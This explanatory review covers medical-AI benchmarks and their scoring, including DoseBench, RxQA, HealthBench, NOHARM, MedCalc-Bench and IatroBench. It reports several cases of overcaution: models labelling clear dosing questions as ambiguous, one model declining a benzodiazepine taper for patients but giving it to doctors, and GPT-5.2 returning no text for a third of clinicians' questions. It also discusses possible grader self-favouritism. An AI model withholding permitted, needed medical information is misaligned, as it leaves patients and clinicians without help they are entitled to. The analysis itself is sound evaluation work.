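GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-4o-mini were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. In one case, it accepted 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within 4,000 mg, although each dose was twice the limit for a single dose. GPT-5.6-terra mostly erred towards caution, classifying many questions as ambiguous when the drug label gave a clear answer. Those errors may frustrate users, but they are much less likely to lead to liver damage.

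Kousar and colleagues then changed the prompt. When given a checklist of things to verify, including missing information, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9% because it too often avoided answering yes or no. Providing the label facts instead raised the accuracy of all eight models, and GPT-5.6-terra reached 67.0%, the highest score in the study. But six of the eight became worse at recognising ambiguous cases, perhaps because the added facts made those cases look answerable.

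Accuracy on DoseBench also depends on following US labels exactly. The label for Extra Strength Tylenol limits the dose to 3,000 mg in 24 hours, while British packs of paracetamol tablets of the same strength allow 4,000 mg. A model that applied the British limit to Tylenol would be marked wrong, even though its advice would be standard in Britain. Kousar and colleagues tested mostly small or old models, and the newest was GPT-5.6-terra.

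### Questions from drug labels

Palepu and colleagues built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, from US drug labels and the British National Formulary, a reference book for prescribers. Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the questions, and the researchers kept only those the model could answer correctly with the label but not without it. Pharmacists then revised the questions, chose the right answers and rated the difficulty.

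AMIE, built on the same Gemini model, took the test against three primary care doctors in each of two countries. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 50.6% without drug references and 57.9% with them, compared with 41.5% and 47.8% for the doctors. The differences between AMIE and the doctors on the easier questions weren't statistically significant. References raised scores by about 21 points on the easier questions but by only 6 or 7 on the harder ones, so looking up the drug label was often not enough to answer the harder questions correctly.

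A referee in the *Peer Review File* for the published study asked whether Gemini might have written questions that suited Gemini. The filter removed questions that Gemini could answer from memory, which should have lowered AMIE's score without references. It also kept questions that Gemini could answer with the label, which should have raised AMIE's score with references. AMIE's lead without references is therefore the better evidence that it knew more than these doctors.

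In reply to the referee, the researchers tested newer models on the 300 US questions. GPT-5 scored 71.7% without labels and 76.3% with them. A version of AMIE built on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0% and 76.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did about as well. These results make a strong bias toward Gemini unlikely and suggest that newer general models have caught up with the specialised system on this test. The 300 questions are now public, so later models may have seen them in training.

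### Why the scores differ so much

| Benchmark | What the model does | Guessing or a fixed answer | Best score | Tested on the best score's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxEval | Selects drugs for a hospital patient | F1 of 31.3 | F1 of 77.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| RxSafeBench, interactions | Chooses the safe drug from three | 33.3% | 38.1% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| RxBench, one right option | Answers a textbook question on a prescription | 20% | 88.1% | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version |
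| DoseBench, without label facts | Permits a dose, forbids it or calls the question ambiguous | 49.6% | 62.2% | GPT-5.4-mini |
| RxQA, US questions with labels | Answers a question about a drug | 25% | 76.3% | GPT-5 and AMIE |

The age of the models explains only part of the range. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored 38.1% on interactions in RxSafeBench, while its May update scored 88.1% on RxBench. Four months of progress can't explain a 50-point difference. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 22.3% on interactions in RxSafeBench, 58.8% in MedGuardBench and 1.4% on exact match in RxEval.

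The tests have different baselines, so the same percentage can mean different things. A score of 50% is twice what guessing would get on RxQA but no better than always answering "no" on DoseBench. The questions were also filtered differently. Chen and colleagues removed wrong options that were too easy, and Palepu and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from memory, whereas RxBench's questions came from textbooks that teach the material. Each answer key relies on a different authority (a hospital's orders, a database, a textbook or a product label), and a careful doctor could disagree with any of them.

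None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026. Scores on RxEval rose by 13 points of F1 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and the newest models would probably do better. RxQA may have less room for improvement. GPT-5 and the newer AMIE both scored 76.3% with the labels available, which could mean that the remaining questions are very hard or that some of the reference answers are wrong. Asking pharmacists to review the questions that both systems missed would help show which explanation is right.

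## Setting the answer key and grading free-text answers

A benchmark designer who asks ten doctors for the right answer will often get two or three different ones. Taking a vote is the simplest solution, but it means marking a model wrong for an answer that three good doctors out of ten would give. The designer can instead keep all ten answers in the key, or break the answer into smaller points on which the doctors agree.

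### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have long used the script concordance test, an exam that keeps the spread of experts' answers. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues describe the format in *Script concordance testing* (2013). The candidate reads a short, deliberately incomplete vignette, a hypothesis (a possible diagnosis, test or treatment) and a new fact, then rates how the fact affects the hypothesis on a scale from −2 to +2. For a diagnosis, −2 means "ruled out or almost ruled out" and +2 means "certain or almost certain". Zero means that the fact makes no difference, not that the candidate doesn't know.

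For the woman with pneumonia, before her X-ray, the hypothesis might be a blood clot in the lung and the new fact a swollen right calf. Such clots often start in a leg, so most doctors would think the hypothesis more likely. Ten experts might answer like this:

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| +1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1.00 |
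| +2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |

The experts' most popular answer earns full credit. Any other answer earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

Experts don't get perfect scores under this rule. The ten experts here would average (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.17) ÷ 10, or 0.77. A model that scores 70% on a script concordance test may therefore be close to expert level, whereas 70% on MedQA would be a poor result for a current model.

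The credits also depend on who is on the panel. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend at least 15 experts for an important exam and warn that scores may become unreliable with fewer than 10. Benchmark designers can rarely recruit that many. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency-room cases, used three emergency physicians because the work took so much specialist time. Under the standard scoring rule, if three experts each chose a different answer, all three answers would earn full credit.

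McCoy and colleagues turned the format into a benchmark for language models, which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. It has 750 questions from ten medical datasets. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that nine of the ten were previously unreleased, so contamination is less likely than with exam questions. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training).

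PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. o1-preview (58.2%), DeepSeek R1 (55.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (52.1%) scored lower. Models did at least as well as students on several datasets but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Newer models have replaced all five.

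GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, yet it beat three models that do. The reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often, and McCoy and colleagues say the models' answers show "striking overconfidence". Models also treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper. In a clinic, a model that took a swollen calf as near proof of a clot might recommend a blood thinner without a scan and stop considering pneumonia.

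The script concordance test's scoring could account for some of the reasoning models' low scores. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) found that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. One reason is that designers tend to drop questions on which the whole panel agrees, and experts are most likely to agree when a fact settles the matter. When Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed a real exam, a candidate who answered 0, the midpoint of the scale, to every question would have outscored most of the candidates who used the scale properly.

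A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons badly about uncertainty. The pattern of its answers is better evidence, especially on questions where most experts chose 0. Publishing the score for always answering 0 alongside the models' scores would show how much credit a cautious style earns.

### Agreeing with a panel and being right

When a panel is wrong, this scoring rule rewards models for making the same mistake. Suppose researchers had found that, among patients like this woman, a swollen calf was three times as common in those with a clot as in those without. The swelling would then raise her chance of a clot from, say, 10% to 25%. The three experts who chose 0 would be wrong, but their answer would still earn half credit. If six experts had chosen 0 and three +1, the wrong answer would earn twice as much credit as the right one.

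Defenders of the test reply that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students 64.9. In a larger comparison, fourth-year students averaged 68.9 and third-year students 64.0. The test evidently measures something that people learn in medical training. But experienced doctors would agree with a panel of experienced doctors even if both held the same outdated belief, so these results don't answer the objection. Basing questions on measured frequencies would answer it, but many decisions have no such measurements, and for those a panel's judgement is the best key available.

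Keeping or discarding minority opinions can change a score considerably. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with the St. Gallen 2025 panel of breast cancer experts on questions without a settled answer. First-choice agreement ranged from 54% to 64%. It rose to between 77% and 89% when the top two choices counted and yes-or-no questions were left out. Some of that rise is due to chance, because random guessing on a three-option question would succeed 33% of the time with one choice and 67% with two.

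Script concordance tests also supply the hypothesis and the new fact, so they can't test whether a model would have thought of a clot or looked at the patient's legs. Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that these tests cover only one stage of clinical reasoning. Testing the other stages requires longer answers, which need a different kind of answer key.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a case-specific list of things an answer should or should not contain, each worth points. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies rubrics to 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Physicians wrote the criteria, and a language model decides which ones each answer meets. The score for a conversation is the total points for the criteria met, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available.

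A small rubric for the woman with pneumonia might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives an antibiotic that is safe with her allergy | +10 |
| Adjusts the dose interval for her kidneys | +6 |
| Orders blood cultures | +4 |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the fever | −8 |

An answer that gives only a safe antibiotic scores 10 of 20 points, or 50%. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but adds ibuprofen scores 12 of 20, or 60%, although the ibuprofen could damage her kidneys. Raising the ibuprofen penalty from 8 points to 12 would make the antibiotic-only answer score higher. A rubric lets doctors agree on the parts of an answer without agreeing on one ideal plan, but they still have to decide how many useful actions make up for a harmful one.

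In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians. They cover consultations, documentation and medical research, so not all of them involve a decision about a patient. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in about a third of the conversations, doctors deliberately tried to expose weaknesses. The hardest conversations also appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that a model gives half-adequate answers to a doctor's everyday questions.

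The KMed team at NAVER, a South Korean internet company, published newer scores in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) in November.

| Source of the answers | OpenAI's test, April 2026 | NAVER's test, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 66.5 |
| KMed-31B | – | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | – |
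| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Physicians, with web access and no time limit | 43.7 | – |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as the grader and NAVER used GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.5 points higher in NAVER's test. The newer models lead by more than that, so they have probably improved, but by how much is uncertain.

OpenAI built the benchmark, the winning product and the model that graded the answers. It could have tuned the product to the kinds of request in the benchmark without training on the test. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone, but the published figures don't show how much of that gain came from better medical advice and how much from a closer fit to the rubrics. The selection of cases may have worked against OpenAI. If the doctors were probing an OpenAI assistant for weaknesses, the hard cases would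 be especially difficult for OpenAI's models. The benchmark is openly available, and a competitor's model came first in NAVER's test even though an OpenAI model graded the answers. That result is some evidence against a strong bias.

That first place may depend on how much credit long answers get. Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so HealthBench Professional also defines a length-adjusted score, but NAVER's main comparison uses unadjusted scores. A doctor between appointments might well prefer a shorter answer, so it makes sense to check both scores before choosing a model.

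Developers can also train models to do well on rubrics. NAVER built KMed-31B from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and part of the training rewarded answers that met criteria written by language models. On HealthBench Hard, the 1,000 most difficult conversations in the original benchmark, the score rose from 23.8 to 51.5, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.3. On multiple-choice questions about published clinical cases, the model's score stayed at 78%, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. The training encouraged the model to ask for missing information and check the premises of a request, which are useful habits that exams don't measure. But the model may also have learned to write in ways that graders reward. Asking doctors to compare the two models' answers without a rubric would help separate these explanations.

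### How a language model grades an answer

Before language models could grade, researchers often scored free text by counting the words it shared with a reference answer. Warner and colleagues point out that this fails on synonyms and abbreviations. For example, "heart attack" shares no words with "myocardial infarction". Word counts can also miss opposite meanings, since "start levofloxacin" and "stop levofloxacin" differ by only one word. An LLM grader can judge meaning and costs far less than a doctor.

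Wu and colleagues built a three-stage grader for NOHARM. Gemini 3 Flash extracts the separate actions from a model's answer, then matches them to the rubric, which lists actions that specialists rated for benefit and harm. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the result and corrects errors. The grader labels each action in the rubric as not addressed, partly addressed or fully addressed. For the woman with pneumonia, "give levofloxacin, adjusted for kidney function" might count as partly addressing an action that specifies 750 mg every 48 hours.

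The researchers compared the grader's verdicts with 1,410 labels from three physicians. They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which confusing "not addressed" with "partly addressed" counts half as much as confusing it with "fully addressed". The grader's average kappa with the physicians was 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians themselves. The grader's kappa was similar when other models did the review stage, at 0.816 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.801 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

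These figures don't mean that the grader was more accurate than the doctors. If doctors made independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no labels, two doctors would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), while a perfect grader would agree with each doctor on 90%. A grader that agrees with doctors about as often as they agree with one another is therefore roughly as reliable as another doctor, which is good enough for grading thousands of answers, provided its mistakes don't favour particular models.

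MedHELM reduces its dependence on any one grader by using a jury of several models. Warner and colleagues followed its example for most of the open-ended tests in *Medmarks*, pairing GPT-5 mini with either Grok 4.1 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

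### What high agreement doesn't rule out

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can share a misconception about a drug or a disease. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, a panel of model judges reached a Krippendorff's alpha (like kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.79. The researchers designed the panel to limit judges' preference for models from their own family, but they still caution that agreement among judges doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. Agreement with doctors is better evidence, since doctors' mistakes are less likely to match a model's.

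Small disagreements between graders can also change the scores if they all go in one direction. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests models on laboratory protocols rather than patients, graded 20 tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra and again with Claude Opus 5. The two graders gave identical marks 81.2% of the time and were within one level 99.95% of the time. Yet scores averaged 5.7 points higher with Claude Opus 5 as the grader, and two pairs of models swapped places.

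Claude Opus 5's own score rose most, by 10.6 points. It may have favoured its own style, but a stronger model may also give more nearly correct answers that a lenient grader would accept. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came second, had the next largest rise. Wu and colleagues checked for such favouritism by trying several graders, and OpenAI's models still scored highest when Claude and Gemini models did the grading.

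Comparing a language model's grading with doctors' grading is also unlikely to reveal an advantage for long answers. If a 1,000-word answer mentions eight of ten required actions, a doctor and a language model will both mark eight as present. The advantage comes from the rubric, because it may not deduct marks for the time a reader needs to find those eight actions among thirty others. NOHARM limits the advantage by scoring precision as well as recall, so a model loses marks for recommending actions that the specialists rated as uncertain or inappropriate.

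Short answers can lose marks for actions they only imply. If a model writes "admit her and follow the hospital's pneumonia protocol", most doctors would assume this includes oxygen and blood cultures. A grader that requires an explicit order would mark both as missing. Wu and colleagues found their grader very strict about this, and suggest that some of these omissions would matter only if a doctor followed the plan without further thought.

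The high kappa doesn't show whether such strictness is fair, because physicians who apply the rubric just as literally will agree with the grader. Most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so the rule for implied actions could greatly affect its results. Researchers could measure that effect by asking doctors which missing actions they would have taken anyway after reading the plan, then rescoring the models without counting those as errors.

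### Errors in the key

Even a perfect grader gives wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the key of MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One such score, CURB-65, helps doctors decide whether someone with pneumonia needs to be in hospital. It is based on confusion, blood urea, breathing rate, blood pressure and age.

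Language models helped write the answer key. GPT-3.5 matched patients' notes to suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and scripts did the arithmetic. Each step introduced errors. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and recorded an impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. Another question asked for a correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

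Doctors' time is expensive, so Ye and colleagues used a model to find the labels most worth checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and code execution, recalculated each of the 1,047 test answers five times without access to the original key. The researchers generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, which left 887 questions. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of them, and on another 66 the model labeled the score impossible to calculate from the notes. Together, these make up 27% of the full test.

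Three physicians then answered 50 of the questions with the largest disagreements, one physician per question and mostly without seeing either answer. The original key matched the physician's answer in 10 cases and the new key in 37. The new answers are clearly better, but if the physicians were right, they were still wrong in 13 of these difficult cases. If the original key were also correct in a fifth of all 286 disagreements, about 229 of its labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test. That excludes any errors among the 160 questions on which the runs didn't agree.

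With so many wrong labels, a better model can't score much higher. A model that gave the new answer to all 887 questions would score only about 68% against the original key (601 ÷ 887). Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against that key, so they appeared to be failing a third of the questions when their scores had almost no room to improve. Against the corrected key, they scored 16 to 23 points higher. Some of that rise could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because physicians had checked only 50 of the answers.

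Developers also use benchmark answers to train models. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 8B in the same way, one on the original labels and the other on the new ones. Both started at 28% on the physicians' 50 questions. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%. On the 887 questions, where the two sets of labels mostly agree, the gap was about 9 points.

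A newer LLM grader can sometimes compensate for a bad key. Warner and colleagues noticed that some graders had enough medical knowledge to overrule poor reference answers, which they call both a benefit and an issue. Correct answers then get credit, but the score depends partly on the grader's medical knowledge and may change with a different grader. MedCalc-Bench compares each number with the key automatically, so its grading can't compensate for a bad key.

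A key also needs a way to mark a question as unanswerable. The notes on the woman with pneumonia give her age but not her breathing rate or blood pressure, so nobody can calculate her CURB-65 score. If the key lists a score anyway, it rewards a model for inventing the missing values and penalises one for requesting them. Ye and colleagues kept such questions in the test and changed the correct answer to "N/A".

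MedCalc-Bench's creators have since released two revised versions, so a score on it means little without the version number. Anthropic reported results on the benchmark when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce them and concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original answer key.

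## Measuring potential harm to patients

Accuracy counts a forgotten vaccination and a missed cancer as one error each. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy even though one makes mostly harmless mistakes and the other makes potentially fatal ones. NOHARM, Wu and colleagues' eConsult benchmark, weights each error by the harm it could do to the patient. The researchers revised it heavily in July 2026, changing the scoring, the models and the number of tasks from the December 2025 version.

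### How NOHARM rates an action

The July version has 100 eConsult cases and ten variants of each, or 1,100 tasks. The model answers each task with a free-text management plan, according to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, the public page of ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM. A full run costs about $125 to $400 for a large model, less than the answer key cost to produce.

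Wu and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1, for good and bad recommendations on each case to build a list of what a plan might contain. A physician, helped by two of the models, merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists in the field, then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. They judged whether the expected benefit to the patient outweighed the expected harm, and ignored cost.

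The further a rating is from 5, the more severe the error. The harm comes from omitting the action if the rating is above 5, and from carrying it out if the rating is below 5.

| Rating | Verdict on the action | Possible harm from an error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe, if omitted | 24 |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate, if omitted | 8 |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild, if omitted | 1 |
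| 4–6 | Uncertain | None specified | ⅓ |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild, if done | 1 |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate, if done | 8 |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe, if done | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. If one doctor rated it moderate, it counts as moderate. The doctors' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but a range that wide can include both mild and severe harm.

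The list of actions may omit some that none of the eight models suggested. The score depends on actions that match the list, so an unlisted action from a newer model would apparently not count, whether it was good or dangerous.

### A missed scan and a harmful drug

Suppose that six weeks after leaving hospital, the woman with pneumonia feels better, but her chest aches and the white patch on her X-ray hasn't cleared. Her family doctor asks a lung specialist what to do. At her age, a patch that persists could be a cancer that the infection was hiding. With invented ratings, two plans might compare like this:

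| Action | Ratings | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan of the chest | 9, 9, 9 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Repeat kidney tests | 8, 8, 9 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Advice to return at once if she coughs up blood | 8, 9, 8 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 7, 7, 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Lung function test | 5, 5, 6 | ⅓ | Yes | No |
| Ibuprofen for the ache | 1, 1, 2 | 8 | No | Yes |

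Each plan contains three of the four appropriate actions and one other action. Unweighted precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75 for both plans.

NOHARM's main score is a severity-weighted F1, calculated from points instead of the number of actions. The appropriate actions are worth 41 points in total. Plan A has 40 of them, for a recall of 0.98, and Plan B has 17, for a recall of 0.41. If precision is the share of a plan's points that belong to appropriate actions, Plan A's is 40 ÷ 40.33, or 0.99, and Plan B's is 17 ÷ 25, or 0.68. The weighted F1 is then 0.98 for Plan A and 0.52 for Plan B. Plan B also counts as a case with potential for severe harm, because all three doctors gave the missing scan a 9.

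Small differences in judgement can change these numbers a lot. If the third doctor had also given ibuprofen a 1, ibuprofen's weight would have risen from 8 to 24 and Plan B's F1 would have fallen to 0.41. If Plan B had said "consider further imaging", the grader might have given it half credit for partly addressing the scan. Recall would then have risen from 0.41 to 0.71.

Wu and colleagues searched for weights that could change slightly without reordering the models much. This makes the ranking more stable, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is three times as bad as a moderate one. A hospital that cares almost entirely about avoiding deaths would do better to look at the share of cases with a severe error.

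A real NOHARM case shows that a dangerous plan can sound reasonable. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, with shaking, a rash and unstable blood pressure, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to hold the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead advised going ahead with the next infusion, but more slowly and after a steroid and an antihistamine. Its plan included close monitoring and a warning that the next reaction could be worse.

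### The July 2026 results

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if doctors had followed it exactly. AMBOSS, which makes the retrieval tool LiSA for doctors, reports in its announcement *Independent benchmark* (2026) that LiSA had the lowest rate.

The researchers also scored a baseline that reassured every patient and recommended no tests or treatment. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The highest rate among the systems was only about a third lower than this, while LiSA's was more than nine tenths lower. Refusing to answer isn't a safe default either, because these patients had problems that needed attention, even though a model that declines every question never recommends a harmful drug.

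In NOHARM, errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share was larger among the weaker systems. A safety test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss most of them. Omissions may also be harder for a doctor to catch, because a missing scan doesn't appear on the screen the way a wrong drug does.

Part of the clinical retrieval tools' lead over the best general models may come from instructions that the tools' makers have already written. General models reached their best scores only when the prompt asked for completeness, whereas the clinical tools didn't need such a prompt. General models also did better when a second model checked their answers, and they scored 2.6 points higher on average with this review than when they checked their own answers.

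The test can't reliably rank the clinical tools by severe harm, because the differences between them weren't statistically significant. The 1,100 tasks provide much less information than 1,100 independent tasks would, since a model that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions of a case at 0.5 to 0.85. With 11 versions per case, the effective number of independent cases is 1,100 ÷ (1 + 10 × correlation), or between 116 and 183. LiSA's 2.9% is then equivalent to about four or five cases, and its true rate on cases like these could plausibly be from 1% to 7%.

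Every model scored lower on the variants, but the edits may not account for the whole decline. One of the measures is a model's lowest score across the versions of a case, which can fall but not rise as versions are added. If a model's score on an unchanged case varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 11 runs would be about 8 points below its average. Running the unchanged case 11 times would show how much of the decline comes from the edits. The clinical tools' smaller decline is still useful to know, because doctors want consistent advice whatever causes the inconsistency.

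GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were among the newest general models in July, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The highest score reported since then is 88.6%, which Medscape announced on 29 November 2026 for its own model, Clarus. Medscape listed its competitors' best scores as 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. Because the test has so few independent cases, a lead of 2.4 points is weak evidence that Clarus gives better advice.

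### Old figures that still circulate

The December 2025 version found potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases and attributed 76.6% of errors to omission. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) quoted both figures in March, when they were current. But at the end of July, *Fortune*'s *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) presented the December figure of 76.6% as a result of the new tests. It also described the benchmark as 1,100 real cases, although 1,000 of them are edited variants.

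The figures of 22.2% in December and 24.6% in July each describe the worst system in its own group, and the two versions of NOHARM used different systems, prompts and scoring. The rise therefore doesn't mean that AI advice became more dangerous. The July figure on omissions also covers only severe errors. December's headline score combined safety, completeness and restraint, so it can't be compared with July's weighted F1. NOHARM scores should therefore be quoted with their version and measure.

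### Disputes over NOHARM

No patient received any of this advice. NOHARM measures what could happen if a doctor carried out a plan exactly as written, and Wu and colleagues caution against reading its harm rates as rates of actual harm. Many of the potential harms would never occur, because the doctor would order the missing test anyway or the patient would come back when the symptoms got worse. But researchers can't ethically wait for injuries to find out which systems are dangerous, and written cases let them find bad advice before anyone acts on it. Measuring how often doctors would catch the errors requires experiments with doctors.

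The scoring could also make the absolute rates too high or too low. The grader is strict about actions that a plan only implies, which raises the number of omissions, while the unanimity rule reduces the number of errors that count as severe. Comparisons between systems are more reliable because the same rules apply to all of them. The strict grading could still favour systems that state every action explicitly, but penalising long answers barely changed the ranking.

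Another complaint is that the ratings reflect the habits of academic medical centres. Requiring all three raters to agree filters out one rater's unusual opinion but not a habit they all share. Adding raters from small clinics and publishing separate scores based on each group's ratings would show how much these habits affect the results.

The sharpest dispute is between companies. In July, Mullie (2026) announced in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that his company's tool, Doximity Ask, had beaten OpenEvidence's. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Lazarus that a rigorous method "does not allow AIs with perfect memories to ask for 're-tests'". He also pointed out that NOHARM hadn't been peer reviewed. OpenEvidence (2026) made the same point in a press release, but the release's headline relied on NOHARM data about which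 tools doctors chose to use.

Nadler's concern about re-tests is reasonable in principle. A company that keeps the questions from a first attempt could prepare for a second. Even without preparation, the better of two equally noisy results is on average about half a standard deviation too high. Wu and colleagues report that one system was being updated when they tested clinical products by hand, and that its maker requested a repeat. They published both results, so readers can disregard the second. This prevents a company from quietly keeping only its better score, though it doesn't rule out preparation.

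Doximity has since changed its claim. In a nearly identical post from October, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Phull (2026) says that Doximity Ask outperformed leading general models and no longer mentions OpenEvidence. AMBOSS claims first place, ahead of both companies. Since the clinical tools' severe-harm rates didn't differ significantly, buyers should give little weight to any company's claim that its tool is safer than the other clinical tools.

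### Other ways to score dangerous errors

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CSEDB, which has a simpler design than NOHARM because it weights types of error instead of each action in each case. It has 2,069 open-ended questions from 26 hospital departments and scores answers on 17 safety criteria and 13 effectiveness criteria, with weights from 1 to 5. Ignoring a severe allergy has a weight of 5, a dose that doesn't suit the patient's organ function has 3, and a poor follow-up plan has 2.

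The most serious error in CSEDB therefore counts only five times as much as the least serious one, compared with 24 times in NOHARM. This means a model could more easily offset a fatal mistake in CSEDB by doing well elsewhere. Fixed weights also don't account for differences between patients. For the woman with weak kidneys, a poor follow-up plan that leaves a possible cancer unexamined could do more harm than a slightly wrong dose.

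Six models from mid-2025 averaged 57.2% overall, with 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. Their scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because every criterion with the highest weight is pass-or-fail, while many less serious ones allow partial credit. Still, the lowest safety scores included those for contraindicated drugs, dangerous interactions and ignored allergies, which are the errors a hospital would most want to avoid.

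The comparison between models deserves more caution. MedGPT scored 15.3% higher than the second-best model, and the study's first author works for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, and a version of it was also among the six models tested, all of which are now old.

For *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, Eroğlu and Eroğlu (2026) wrote 60 cases of abnormal cervical screening results. They classified each answer as exactly right, imperfect but safe, or unsafe, instead of using numerical weights. In March 2026, with a prompt that named the relevant US guideline, all of GPT-5.3's answers were safe, compared with 98.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 75% of DeepSeek V3.2's.

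Across all models and prompts, the error rate rose from 3.1% in simple cases to 29% in complex ones, where the right step often depended on earlier test results. Undermanagement (doing too little) was among the most frequent errors. This agrees with NOHARM's finding on omissions, although the cases and scoring are quite different. The three groups are easy to understand and don't depend on anyone's choice of weights, but they don't distinguish between a dangerous delay and a deadly one. Also, the two specialists who graded the answers had written the answer key.

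### When the patient asks instead of the doctor

NOHARM's questions all come from doctors, so the benchmark can't detect whether a model gives patients less information, or expresses it less urgently, than it does with doctors.

*IatroBench* (2026) scores answers separately for harm from bad advice and harm from missing advice. Some of its 60 scenarios appear both as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. All five models compared on both versions gave more information in the doctor's version. One model wrote a schedule for coming off benzodiazepines when a doctor asked for it, but not when a patient did. Stopping these sedatives suddenly can cause seizures.

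If a model answers a question from a doctor but not from a patient, lack of knowledge evidently isn't the reason. Claude Opus showed this pattern. Llama 4 did badly on both versions, which looks more like a lack of skill. The comparison excludes GPT-5.2 because that model returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, though it answered all of the patients'.

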